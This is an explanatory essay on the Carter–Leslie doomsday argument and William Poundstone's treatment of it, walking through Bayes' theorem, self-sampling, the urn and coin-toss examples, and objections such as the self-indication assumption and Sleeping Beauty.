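# William Poundstone on the Carter–Leslie doomsday argument in The Doomsday Calculation

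## Poundstone's book, Carter, Leslie and the ideas needed to follow them

The doomsday argument is a family of arguments in philosophy and probability theory about humanity's likely future, based on our present position in its history. We can picture every human who will ever live standing in a line in order of birth. People alive today have an ordinary place in the line if our species dies out within a few centuries, but they are almost at the front if it settles the galaxy. Supporters of the argument hold that it would be surprising to be so near the front, and that early extinction is therefore more probable than we would otherwise think.

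The British cosmologist Brandon Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s, and John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, developed and defended it. Their version, the Carter–Leslie argument, starts from an ordinary estimate of the risk of extinction and raises that estimate. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, later devised his own version, which predicts how long a thing will last purely from how long it has lasted so far.

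### The book

William Poundstone presented both versions to general readers in *The Doomsday Calculation*, which Little, Brown Spark published on 4 June 2019. Poundstone is a journalist and the author of seventeen books, including *Fortune's Formula* and *Are You Smart Enough to Work at Google?* He has also written for the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Harper's*.

In an FAQ for the book, Poundstone said his recipe for popular science is to find a topic on which "many smart people disagree". The doomsday argument is such a topic. Besides Carter, Leslie and Gott, he counts the physicist Holger Bech Nielsen among those who have advanced it, and he says that an even larger group of equally prominent people have attacked it as a fallacy.

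Leon (2020), who reviewed the British edition, *How to Predict Everything*, for the bookseller NHBS, says the first half of the book introduces the argument and the probability theory behind it, compares Gott's reasoning with Carter and Leslie's, and goes through twelve common refutations that Poundstone thinks fail. In the second half, Poundstone applies the same style of reasoning to whether we live in a computer simulation, whether a physics experiment could destroy the universe, whether artificial intelligence is a danger, and why we see no sign of extraterrestrials. The last question returns to the subject of the first half, since any estimate of how many civilisations exist depends on how long they survive.

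In *The Doomsday Calculation* Poundstone reports the work of Hendrik Bessembinder, who examined every stock on three American exchanges from 1926 to 2015 and found a median life of barely seven years. Investors rarely notice this because the well-known indexes drop companies that stop doing well, so anyone who looks only at an index sees survivors. This kind of error, in which the way we get a sample distorts what we conclude from it, comes up constantly in the doomsday literature.

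Leon found the book fun but lacking focus. A notice in RealClearBooks' *How Much Time Do We Have Left?* (2019) praised Poundstone for arguing persuasively for one point of view and then for its opposite. This habit makes the book lively, but it also means that Poundstone does not necessarily accept a case he argues well.

### How the argument reached print

Carter was already known for the anthropic principle, which he named in 1974. In its ordinary form, the principle is that we can observe only from places and times that allow observers to exist, so we have to correct our evidence for that bias. The doomsday argument grew out of this idea. Lubbock, in *The Odds on Doomsday*, dates Carter's reasoning to 1980, when he applied the principle to the human species and asked where in its history a human being would most likely find himself. Leslie remembers it as a few years later.

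Carter spoke about the doomsday argument but did not publish it. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, describe Leslie as building on "largely unpublished lectures". In the paper people usually cite, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), Carter compares how long intelligent life took to evolve on Earth with the time available. He concludes that the evolutionary chain contained at least one highly improbable step but probably no more than two. He also sets out the method used in the doomsday argument, which compares hypotheses in the light of evidence, and insists on allowing for the conditions under which the evidence reached us. He does not apply this method to human extinction, and *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, a later attempt to reconstruct his reasoning, relies on analogy with the cases he did publish.

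Leslie had even less to go on. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book on anthropic reasoning, Leslie heard rumours of Carter's discovery from the physicist Frank Tipler. Leslie published his reconstruction, "Risking the World's End", in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society* in May 1989. The annotated bibliography *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists it as the first exposition of the argument. Gott, who had found the argument independently, published his version in *Nature* in 1993.

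It is not entirely clear why Carter held back. According to Leon's account of Poundstone's book, he was reluctant to discuss the idea widely and later encouraged Leslie to promote it. Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, writes that Carter saw where the reasoning led "to his dismay". But he did not disown the argument. Carter (2004), in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, credits the thesis chiefly to Leslie and calls its conclusion "rather obvious": we are unlikely to have been born exceptionally early in our civilisation's history, so the number of people still to be born is unlikely to be much larger than the number already born. The argument leaves open how this would happen, and Carter suggests two possibilities. A catastrophe, presumably of our own making, might cut our numbers off fairly soon, or they might begin to shrink even sooner and dwindle over a long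 period.

### The End of the World

Leslie makes his case most fully in *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (Routledge, 1996). Two chapters list the dangers, and others cover judging risks, the reasons for prolonging human history, the doomsday argument, tests of it, and nuclear revenge.

The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced Leslie's long catalogue of threats in his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). The list opens with familiar threats such as nuclear, biological and chemical war, disease, pollution, the greenhouse effect and the loss of the ozone layer. Next are natural disasters, including volcanoes, asteroids and nearby supernovae, and man-made ones that few people worried about in 1996: nanotechnology, genetic engineering, computers, an unwillingness to rear children, and high-energy experiments that might set off a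 change in the state of space that would destroy everything. Leslie lists "Something-we-know-not-what" twice, once among the natural disasters and once among the man-made ones.

He also lists risks from philosophy, which begin the ethical part of the book. In *The end is nigh*, an article announcing the book, Leslie (1996) attacks thinkers who hold that the extinction of all intelligent life would be no tragedy. On one such view, people who might live in future generations cannot have a right to be born, so nobody is wronged if we destroy the ozone layer and they never live. Leslie thinks this is bad philosophy and a danger in its own right, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". As Bostrom explains, Leslie takes the doomsday argument to show that the risks are greater than we thought, not that doom will strike soon. He hopes that people who accept this will work harder to reduce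 the risks, for instance by pressing for nuclear disarmament or watching for objects on a collision course with Earth.

Leslie published two estimates in one year of the risk of human extinction within five centuries. In the article he puts it at about 5% on a survey of the dangers alone, and says that the doomsday argument raised his estimate to 40%. In the book, as Bracewell quotes it, he puts the probability of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of 30% or more. The two estimates are compatible, since "as high as" sets an upper limit on survival, but Leslie calculated neither, and he calls the 5% a "guesstimate". Bracewell complained that after so much discussion of risk assessment, Leslie declined to combine the separate risks by standard actuarial methods and reported only what he felt inclined to say. The complaint is fair, and the percentages are best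 read as one well-informed person's judgement.

Poundstone spoke to Leslie for his book and quotes him as saying that "you very seldom get papers saying somebody is right", because it is so much easier to publish one saying that someone is wrong. Refutations of the doomsday argument far outnumber defences, but if Leslie is correct, they would do so whether or not the argument was sound. Bostrom, who thinks the argument ultimately fails, prints a list of thirteen distinguished supporters that he got from Leslie. It includes the philosophers J.J.C. Smart and Antony Flew, but their support does not settle whether the argument is sound either.

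### Bayes' theorem

Settling it requires a rule for how evidence should change a probability. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman. After Bayes died in 1761, his friend Richard Price found a manuscript describing it among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later made the idea widely known.

Kirkus Reviews' *The Doomsday Calculation* illustrates the theorem with a mammogram. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer and that the test is right 90% of the time, whether or not a woman has cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

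In an example group of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and the test detects nine of them. The other 990 are healthy, but the test wrongly flags a tenth of them, or 99. So 108 women test positive, and nine of those, or 1 in 12, have cancer. (Kirkus Reviews gives the answer as "1 in 9", which does not follow from its own numbers.) The result is lower than most people expect because there are so many healthy women that even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than true ones.

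Three terms describe what happened. The *prior probability* is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence comes in, here 1%. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, here the 90% chance that a woman with cancer tests positive. The *posterior probability* is the probability of the hypothesis once we have taken the evidence into account, here 1 in 12, or about 8%. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

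P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(E) is the overall chance of the evidence, counting both true and false positives. In the example, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.108, which is again 1 in 12.

People often confuse the likelihood with the posterior. If 90% of people with cancer test positive, it doesn't follow that 90% of people who test positive have cancer. Kopf and colleagues draw the same distinction for doomsday. The likelihood is the probability that we would be here now if humanity were to end soon, and the posterior is the probability that humanity will end soon given that we are here now. We want to know the posterior, and calculating it from the likelihood requires a prior. They point out that since nobody has a prior that everyone accepts, nobody can offer a posterior that everyone must accept.

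A second form of the theorem, which Carter used in 1983, makes it easier to compare two hypotheses. The new odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The woman's prior odds of having cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is nine times as probable if she has cancer as if she does not (90% against 10%), so her odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

The same calculation can be applied to Leslie's two percentages. A risk of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and a risk of 40% is odds of 2 to 3. To get from the first to the second, he must have treated our place in history as roughly thirteen times as probable if humanity dies out early as if it survives for long. That factor is cautious by his own standards. In the same article he suggests that about one in ten of all humans would have been alive with us if the species ended soon, against perhaps one in 10,000 if it lasted for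 many more centuries. Taken literally, those figures would have justified a factor of a thousand.

Everything therefore depends on the likelihoods, and Carter's 1983 paper gives an everyday example of how they can mislead. Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and we suspect either mice or rats. We set a mousetrap and catch a mouse. Unless mice were very rare, the catch doesn't change the odds, though it looks like good evidence against the rats. A mousetrap would hardly ever catch a rat, so we would have caught a mouse first on either theory.

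### Birth rank and self-sampling

The evidence in the doomsday argument is one's *birth rank*, or position in the order of all human births. For people alive now it is roughly 100 billion. Estimates vary, partly because authors disagree about when to start counting. London Review of Books' *Apocalypse not just now* uses 50 billion, and Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses 117 billion. This difference matters little when the futures being compared differ in population by a factor of a thousand or more.

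We can infer something about the total number of humans from a birth rank only if we may treat that rank as something like a random draw. Leon gives the example of a raffle, where you can infer something about how many tickets are in circulation from the number on the one you have just bought. A low number would be a coincidence if there were millions of tickets, but not if there were fifty. Poundstone calls the corresponding idea for people "self-sampling", which he explains as thinking of oneself as a random human out of all those who have lived or will live.

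Bostrom's more formal statement, the *self-sampling assumption*, appears in PBS's *The Doomsday Argument*. It holds that, other things being equal, observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all actual observers, past, present and future, in their *reference class*. The reference class is the group of which one considers oneself a random member. For Poundstone's purposes it is all humans, though one could argue for including Neanderthals, or any intelligent being anywhere.

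The self-sampling assumption is that we should reason as though we had been drawn at random from an urn containing all humans, past and future, although no such draw took place. If there will be N humans in all, each birth rank from 1 to N then has probability 1/N, which gives the likelihoods needed for Bayes' theorem.

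## The Carter–Leslie argument step by step

### Two urns

Carter and Leslie reason about humanity as one might about a lottery. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (1996) illustrates the idea with two large urns. One contains ten balls and the other a million, and the balls in each are numbered consecutively from 1. You don't know which urn is which. You take a ball at random from the left-hand urn, and it is number 7.

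The chance of drawing number 7 from the left-hand urn was one in ten if it holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million. The draw is therefore 100,000 times as probable from the small urn. You started with even odds, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that the left-hand urn is the small one, a probability of 99.999%. This part of the argument is uncontroversial, and Bostrom offers to play the urn game for money against anyone who disputes it.

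The raffle ticket example, which Leon reports from Poundstone's book, makes the same point. It is in some ways closer to the human case, because you find yourself holding a number and the total could be anything, not just one of two known figures. The urns make the arithmetic easier, and *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* notes that allowing more possible totals would change the exact figures but not the principle.

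Drawing ball number 7 favours the small urn because, as Bostrom explains, that draw is more probable from the small urn than from the large one. Its improbability alone can't count against the large urn, since every ball is an improbable draw from an urn of a million. The number doesn't have to be near the start, either. Mark Greenberg, who attacked the argument in the London Review of Books, gives the example of an urn containing either 20 or 40 names, from which yours comes out 20th. This is the middle of the larger set, but it still favours the smaller one, because your chance of coming 20th was one in 20 if there were 20 names and one in 40 if there were 40. Leslie often says that a long human future would make us "exceptionally early", but the argument rests on the comparison of likelihoods, not on a feeling that early positions are odd.

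### From balls to people

To apply this to humanity, we replace the balls with people and their numbers with birth ranks. The two urns become two possible histories. In one, humanity dies out early, after 200 billion births. In the other, it survives, spreads through the galaxy and reaches 200 trillion. Bostrom uses these totals, as does much of the later literature. Our birth rank, roughly 100 billion, is possible in both histories, just as ball 7 could have come from either urn.

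But nobody drew us from an urn, and the inference depends on how the draw is made. Greenberg describes an urn with either 10 or 100 balls, in which any balls numbered above 10 are heavy and always sink out of reach. Drawing number 3 is no evidence that this urn holds only 10 balls, because you would draw a number from 1 to 10 either way. If something similar is true of us, our birth rank is no evidence of early extinction.

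The self-sampling assumption fills this gap, and the whole argument depends on it. To support it, the *Primer* describes a hundred people in a hundred cubicles, 90 of them blue on the outside and ten red. Each person guesses her cubicle's outside colour from the inside. If everyone reasons as though she were a random member of the group, everyone guesses blue and 90 people are right, compared with about 50 if everyone tosses a coin. It therefore seems rational for each person to be 90% confident that her cubicle is blue, even if no one assigned the cubicles at random.

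Those last words matter because critics often take the assumption to be a claim about how we came into the world. Bostrom (2001), in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, replies that it concerns what a person should rationally believe, not objective chances. He doubts that he even had a well-defined chance of getting one birth rank instead of another. This makes the assumption easier to accept, but it also means no fact about human reproduction could confirm it. We have to judge it by whether it gives sensible answers in cases like the cubicles, and whether our own case is similar enough to them.

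### The calculation

If we grant the assumption, the likelihoods follow. The probability of having any particular birth rank up to 200 billion is 1 in 200 billion if humanity dies out early and 1 in 200 trillion if it does not. The ratio is 1,000. We get the same ratio if we ignore our exact rank and use only the fact that we are among the first 200 billion people, which is certain on the smaller total and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on the larger. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

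posterior odds of early extinction = 1,000 × prior odds

Suppose that, after looking at threats such as war, disease and asteroids, we put the probability of early extinction at 1%. The prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 1,000 gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 99, or a probability of 1,000/1,099, which is about 91%. If we start from a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, the posterior odds are 1,000 to 9,999, and the posterior probability is about 9%.

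| Prior probability of early extinction | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 1,000 to 19 | 98% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1,000 to 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 999,999 | 1,000 to 999,999 | 0.1% |

The 5% in the top row is the prior Bostrom uses in *The Doomsday Argument*. Olum (2000) observes in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that, with these totals, the posterior is close to 1 unless the prior is about 1 in 1,000 or less.

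The factor of 1,000 depends only on the two totals. If the long future contained only 2 trillion people, the factor would be 10, and a prior of 1% would rise only to about 9%. But if humanity colonised the galaxy, Leslie suggests that fewer than one in ten million of all humans might have lived when we do, against one in ten if the species died out soon. That is a factor of at least a million, enough to turn a prior of one in a million into an even chance. So the argument reduces the probability of the most populous futures the most. Consistent with this, Leslie writes in his 2010 article that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high", while admitting that it is controversial how to apply the principle behind the argument.

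### A shift without a date

This rise in the probability of early extinction is the doomsday shift. It gives no date, and Poundstone warns against expecting a "Nostradamus or Mayan calendar forecast". The argument uses a birth clock, which measures history in births instead of years, and converting births into years requires a further assumption about population. If 200 billion humans will ever live, about 100 billion have yet to be born. With a steady population of 12 billion and a lifespan of 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and the remaining births would take nearly 700 years. With a population of 120 million, they would take about 67,000 years. A small, stable population could therefore last a very long time without people alive today being unusually early in the order of human births.

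The shift also depends on the risk one began with. The argument multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000, not the probability, so a prior of 1% becomes 91%. Someone who is certain that humanity will survive starts with odds of zero, and multiplying them leaves them at zero. Someone who is very confident will end up less confident, but perhaps still confident. Two people can therefore both accept the argument and disagree completely about whether humanity is likely to die out soon.

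The argument therefore also gives no grounds for fatalism. The *Primer* gives the example of work to prevent the misuse of nanotechnology, which lowers the prior probability of early extinction and so lowers the posterior too. In the table, cutting the prior from 1% to 0.1% lowers the posterior from 91% to 50%, and a further tenfold cut lowers it to 9%. A smaller improvement, such as halving a prior of 1%, lowers the posterior only to 83%, although it roughly halves the odds.

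### Leslie's thought experiments

Leslie relies less on calculations like these than on imagined cases. In one, 100,000 technological civilisations of about the same size arise during the life of the universe. We should be slow to believe that ours is the earliest, because if everyone believed this of their own civilisation, only about one person in 100,000 would be right. Leslie often argues this way, asking how many people would win if they all made the same bet.

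The example is persuasive, but all 100,000 civilisations in it exist, whereas only one of the two histories in the doomsday argument will happen. A second thought experiment, which Olum calls God's Coin Toss, is closer to the doomsday argument. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You know this and find that your room is one of the first ten. Leslie and Bostrom reason that before you saw the number, the probability of heads was one half. Heads would guarantee you a room among the first ten, while tails would give you only a 1% chance of one. The odds are therefore now 100 to 1 in favour of heads, a probability of about 99%.

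The crucial step is keeping the probability of tails at one half once you take your own existence into account. Leslie holds that being alive tells you nothing about the coin. As Bostrom explains his view, merely possible people do not find themselves anywhere, and you could hardly have found yourself other than alive. Olum disagrees. He adopts the self-indication assumption, on which you were more likely to exist if God made a thousand people, so your existence already favours tails. This exactly cancels the shift towards heads. The coin toss therefore shows what Leslie is committed to, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects his starting point.

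Another case addresses the worry that we never learned our birth rank the way one learns the number on a ball, because we have always known roughly when we live. In *The End of the World*, Leslie discusses an amnesia chamber, in which you have forgotten your place in history and think it equally likely that there will be few humans or many. Suppose the totals are again 200 billion and 200 trillion. If you learned that your rank was above 200 billion, you would know that the larger total was correct. Bostrom points out that learning the opposite must therefore raise the probability of the smaller total. Otherwise the evidence could lower that probability but never raise it, and your beliefs would be inconsistent.

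Inside the chamber, the probability of a rank above 200 billion is 49.95%, and in all those cases there are many humans. The 50% probability you gave to few humans is therefore all within the remaining 50.05%, and makes up 99.9% of it. Bostrom adds that it makes no difference that we were never really in the chamber. We need to have taken the evidence fully into account, regardless of when we got it, and most people who estimate the risk of extinction have never considered what their birth rank implies.

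Some people who reason this way will be wrong, but Leslie (1997) explains in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument* why that need not discredit the reasoning. He imagines observers divided at random into a large group and a small one, without knowing which group they are in. All of them have equally strong grounds for believing that they are in the large group, though those in the small group are mistaken if they believe it.

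### If the future is still open

In the urns, the coin toss and the chamber, the total is already fixed when you learn your number, but the number of humans who will ever live may not be. Leslie wrote in a 1993 paper that a "potentially much stronger objection" than others is that the number of names in the imaginary urn is not yet settled, because the world is indeterministic (quoted in Franceschi 2009, *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*).

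Franceschi adapts the urn to show why this matters. An urn contains ten balls. A coin toss decides whether someone will add another 990 later, but you draw before any are added, and you get number 5. The probability of drawing it was one in ten however the coin landed, so your draw does not change the odds that the other balls will be added. Olum reaches a similar result with rooms. If an experimenter has to fill the first ten rooms before a truly random coin decides whether to use the other 990, she cannot give you an equal chance of being in any of the thousand, because she does not yet know whether she will need the rest.

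Leslie accepts that the argument is weaker if there is no fact yet about how many humans there will be. This concession is substantial because he thinks our own world is "probably indeterministic", as he writes in the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (1999). He later suggested, in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008), that the argument may not lead to a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world. The concession may also help explain why he raised his own estimate only from 5% to 40%, when his population figures would have justified a much larger increase, although he does not give this reason in the article where the figures appear.

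He still thinks, writing in 1997, that even in an indeterministic world the argument can give us reason not to believe that a long future "is as good as determined". If it were practically certain that someone would add the 990 balls to the adapted urn, we could count them in the total from the start, and a low number would again be surprising. The argument therefore keeps most of its force against people who are sure that humanity will spread across the galaxy, but loses most of it against those who think this might or might not happen.

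*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* offers a way to do the calculation when the future is open. It supposes that a species like ours has a true but unknown chance, x, of dying out after 200 billion individuals instead of 200 trillion. Our birth rank is evidence about x. Across many such species, the proportion of all individuals who are among the first 200 billion of their kind is 1/(1,000 − 999x). This proportion rises with x, so an early birth rank favours theories on which early extinction is common.

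The size of the shift then depends on what we initially thought about x. If every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible, our probability of early extinction rises from 50% to about 86%. If we thought x was probably near the middle of the range, it may rise only to 66%, and if we thought x was probably close to 0 or 1, it may reach 97%. The standard calculation gives 99.9% from the same starting point because it in effect allows x to be only 0 or 1, so that either every such species dies out early or none does. If we already knew that x was exactly one half, learning our birth rank would leave the probability at 50%.

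## The objections and Poundstone's answers

The open future is one of many objections to the doomsday argument. Bostrom says in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that he has met more than a hundred, many of which contradict one another. Poundstone discusses and rejects twelve objections, but Leon does not list them.

Poundstone quotes Bostrom's remark that the argument "does not fail for any trivial reason", and jokes that philosophers publish controversies while trivialities everyone agrees on perish. The remark is not an endorsement, since Poundstone reports that Bostrom does not believe a doomsday shift is justified. The economist Robin Hanson, who rejects the argument in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, also concedes that its defenders can easily rebut most knee-jerk objections.

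### Poundstone's own replies

In his articles about the book, Poundstone responds to three objections. The first is that nobody can predict anything from mathematics alone. In *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity*, Poundstone (2019) admits that this was his own first reaction. He also quotes the physicist Eric Lerner, who called the argument "pseudo-science, a mere manipulation of numbers". Poundstone now thinks the argument deserves serious attention. His calculation uses data on the number of births so far and the current birth rate, and the Carter–Leslie argument can include much more data in its prior.

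Another objection is that the conclusion is too shocking to be true. Poundstone replies that it is not very shocking. He gives humanity even odds of surviving another 760 years, and says that anyone who thinks seriously about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI may find those odds rather good. This is a fair defence of Gott's version of the argument, which Poundstone is using here. It is a weaker defence of the Carter–Leslie version, which can raise a carefully considered estimate of risk from 1% to 91%.

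The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen raised the third objection, that a sharp fall in the birth rate could postpone doomsday. Poundstone accepts this but takes little comfort in it, because the cause might be a global catastrophe that leaves only a handful of survivors. Birth rates can also fall because people choose to have fewer children, and a small population that lasts for tens of thousands of years is a much better outcome than the one he describes.

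### Early humans, small samples and being alive now

Bostrom and Leslie have answered several other common objections. One is that a Cro-Magnon who thought of the doomsday argument would have expected humanity to end long ago. Bostrom replies that reasoning from probabilities will mislead people in unusual positions, and the earliest humans were in a very unusual one. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, nine in ten will be right, though this doesn't tell us whether we are among those nine.

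Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver use a numerical example to make a similar objection. They imagine a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom predicts that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. Only 501 are right, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Bostrom replies that Korb and Oliver chose the boldest prediction a supporter would bet on at even odds. If each person instead predicts a total of at most three times their rank, 667 are right, and if they predict at most thirty times, 967 are right.

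Korb and Oliver also call a sample of one person "catastrophically" small. But a single draw can be strong evidence, as the two urns showed, and sometimes it is conclusive. If you learned that you were the 200 billionth human, you could rule out every smaller total.

A third objection is that we could only be alive now, since we have to be alive when we ask the question. Bostrom thinks this relies on an ambiguity. Anyone who asks the question is alive when they ask it, but that doesn't mean they know what time it is. Someone who doesn't know can reason about where in history they are likely to be.

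Leslie's answer, which Bostrom quotes in his *FAQ*, is another thought experiment. Scientists plan to rear three humans of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. You learn that you are one of these people and that you are female. You should bet that the large batch is female, because if everyone bets that the large batch is their own sex, 5,000 will win and three will lose. It would be a mistake to argue that your genes made you female whichever batch was larger, so you have learned nothing. The example answers the objection well, but like Leslie's case of the 100,000 civilisations, it doesn't show how to compare a large population with a small one when only one of them will ever exist.

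### Does existing favour a larger population?

The self-indication assumption, which Olum applied to God's Coin Toss, addresses exactly that comparison. If humanity will number 200 trillion instead of 200 billion, there are 1,000 times as many people you might have been, so the fact that you exist favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1. With a prior of 1%, the calculation runs as follows:

| Evidence taken into account | Odds of early extinction | Probability |
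|---|---|---|
| The known dangers | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Also that you exist | 1 to 99,000 | 0.001% |
| Also your birth rank | 1,000 to 99,000 | 1% |

The two effects cancel whatever the totals are. If P(N) is the prior probability that there will be N humans, the self-indication assumption multiplies it by N, and updating on your birth rank, which has likelihood 1/N, divides it by N. Bostrom traces the idea to the philosopher Dennis Dieks in 1992 and credits Kopf and colleagues with first showing, in 1994, that the cancellation is exact.

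Bostrom thinks this cancellation may be the best reason to accept the assumption, but that using the assumption against the doomsday argument for that reason alone begs the question. His main reply is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which they consider equally plausible. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers according to the first theory, and a trillion times as many according to the second. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. He says the second theory is a trillion times more likely because it implies more observers. Bostrom argues that if we find this ridiculous, we should not use the same reasoning to escape the doomsday argument.

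Birth rank could cancel the philosopher's conclusion, as it does in the human case, if we knew our position among all observers in the universe, but we know only our position among humans.

The story has persuaded many people, but not everyone. Olum, for example, has tried to answer Bostrom's objections to the self-indication assumption. Infinite populations are also a problem for both sides. The self-indication assumption implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers, as long as this was possible to begin with. On Leslie's view, as Bostrom explains in the *FAQ*, the probability of an infinite population seems to be zero, because any birth rank would then be infinitely early. It is hard to believe that we could settle the question either way without looking at the universe.

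### Sleeping Beauty

Poundstone also discusses probability puzzles, which Goodreads readers list as Sleeping Beauty, the Sailor's Child and the Shooting Room. One of these readers complained that he adds or leaves out details in a way that makes the questions hard to understand. The details matter, and the standard version of Sleeping Beauty shows why people disagree about the self-indication assumption.

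Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Some people say one half, because the coin is fair and she already knew that she would wake up. Others say one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. On the second answer, waking up is evidence for more awakenings, much as existing is evidence for more people under the self-indication assumption.

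Suppose the researchers then tell her it is Monday. If she answered one third, she was treating Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails as equally likely. Ruling out Tuesday leaves two equal possibilities, so her probability of heads rises to one half. If she answered one half, she was giving one quarter to each of the two awakenings after tails, so ruling out Tuesday raises her probability of heads to two thirds.

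This last step is a small doomsday shift, since learning that she is early makes her favour the shorter series of awakenings. If tails led to 1,000 awakenings and she learned that this was the first, the probability of heads would rise from 50% to 99.9%, as in Bostrom's calculation for humanity. Someone who starts from one half and applies Bayes' theorem has to accept this. The result looks especially strange if the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, which they can do because they wake her on Monday in any case. Before anyone has tossed the coin, she would be two-thirds sure that it will land heads, even though it is fair. Leslie could appeal to the open future, but that does not help him if the coin has already landed.

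### Greenberg's missing balls

Greenberg's criticism of Leslie in the London Review of Books also depends on whether you would have existed in a smaller population. He describes an urn that contains either ten balls or 100. If there are 100, they are numbered 1 to 100, but if there are ten, their numbers could be any ten of those. If you draw number 3, you learn nothing about how many balls there are, because the chance of drawing it was 1 in 100 either way. With ten balls, there was a 1 in 10 chance that number 3 was in the urn and a 1 in 10 chance of drawing it if it was.

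Drawing a low-numbered ball is evidence for the smaller urn only if both urns are certain to contain that ball. Greenberg argues that we can't both meet this condition and be random humans. Someone picked at random from 200 trillion people would almost certainly be one of those who would never exist if humanity died out early. If you are certain to exist whether or not humanity dies out early, you must be one of the early people, so your position is not random.

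When Greenberg pressed him, Leslie answered that only the actual course of history matters, and you definitely exist in it. Greenberg replied, correctly, that the argument has to compare different possible histories. Bostrom's better answer is that the self-sampling assumption concerns rational belief, not objective chances, so it does not imply that you could have been someone else, such as a person of the sixteenth century. This avoids the contradiction, but someone who prefers the self-indication assumption can adopt a different rule of reasoning.

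### Who counts

Either rule needs a reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Besides the question of Neanderthals and aliens, Scientific American asks whether it would count as doom if our descendants became cyborgs who no longer resembled us.

The choice of reference class determines what the argument predicts. Bostrom explains in the *FAQ* that "doomsday", in the technical sense, is the point after which no more members of the class exist. If the class contains only humans like us, the argument might mean that we will soon evolve into something more advanced, which he would welcome. If it also includes these successors, the argument counts against there being very many of them and points towards the extinction of all intelligent life. Poundstone leaves room for both outcomes at the end of his book, where he describes "a boundary of the reference class" somewhere ahead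 of us.

The choice of reference class also affects how much the argument raises the probability of early extinction. Suppose the class includes 200 trillion beings on other planets who will exist whatever happens to humanity. The total is about 200 trillion if we die out early and 400 trillion if we don't. Being an early human is only about twice as probable if the total is smaller, so a 1% risk of early extinction rises to 2% instead of 91%.

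Knowing how other civilisations fare can also cancel the doomsday argument. Bostrom imagines a million civilisations that each have 200 billion members over their whole history and a million that each have 200 trillion. Ours is one of these, but we don't know which kind. Nearly everyone lives in a large civilisation, so before we consider our birth rank, we should think that ours is probably large. Taking our early rank into account then cancels this shift and returns us to our original estimate of the risk, without the self-indication assumption. Leslie denies that we have to count these outsiders. Bostrom thinks we do, but adds that merely suspecting that aliens exist isn't enough to cancel the argument. If we have no idea what proportion of civilisations are large, our early rank is a reason to think that most are small.

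Bostrom uses the same idea to deal with the baby paradox, in which a clever one-year-old applies the doomsday argument to her own life and concludes that she will almost certainly die before she is 40. Her mistake is to compare the present moment only with other moments of her own life, when she should include other people's lives too. We know from experience how long human lives usually last, but we have no such experience with civilisations.

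Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* suggests that counting every organism that has ever lived would move the predicted apocalypse into the distant future. But with this broader class, the prediction would be about the end of all life, and humans could die out long before then.

### Is random sampling an empirical claim?

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science at the University of Wisconsin, objects to the assumption that we can treat our position as random. He argues in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* that this assumption is a claim about the world and that the evidence is against it.

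Leslie had defended the urn comparison with everyday examples. In one, an arrow hits you as you walk around a small island, and you use an urn to work out whether someone aimed it at you. The urn contains a slip of paper for every square foot of the island, and only one has your name on it. Sober has no objection to this, because an archer either aims or shoots at random, and the urn represents one of these processes. But he sees nothing that could have assigned you a random time in human history.

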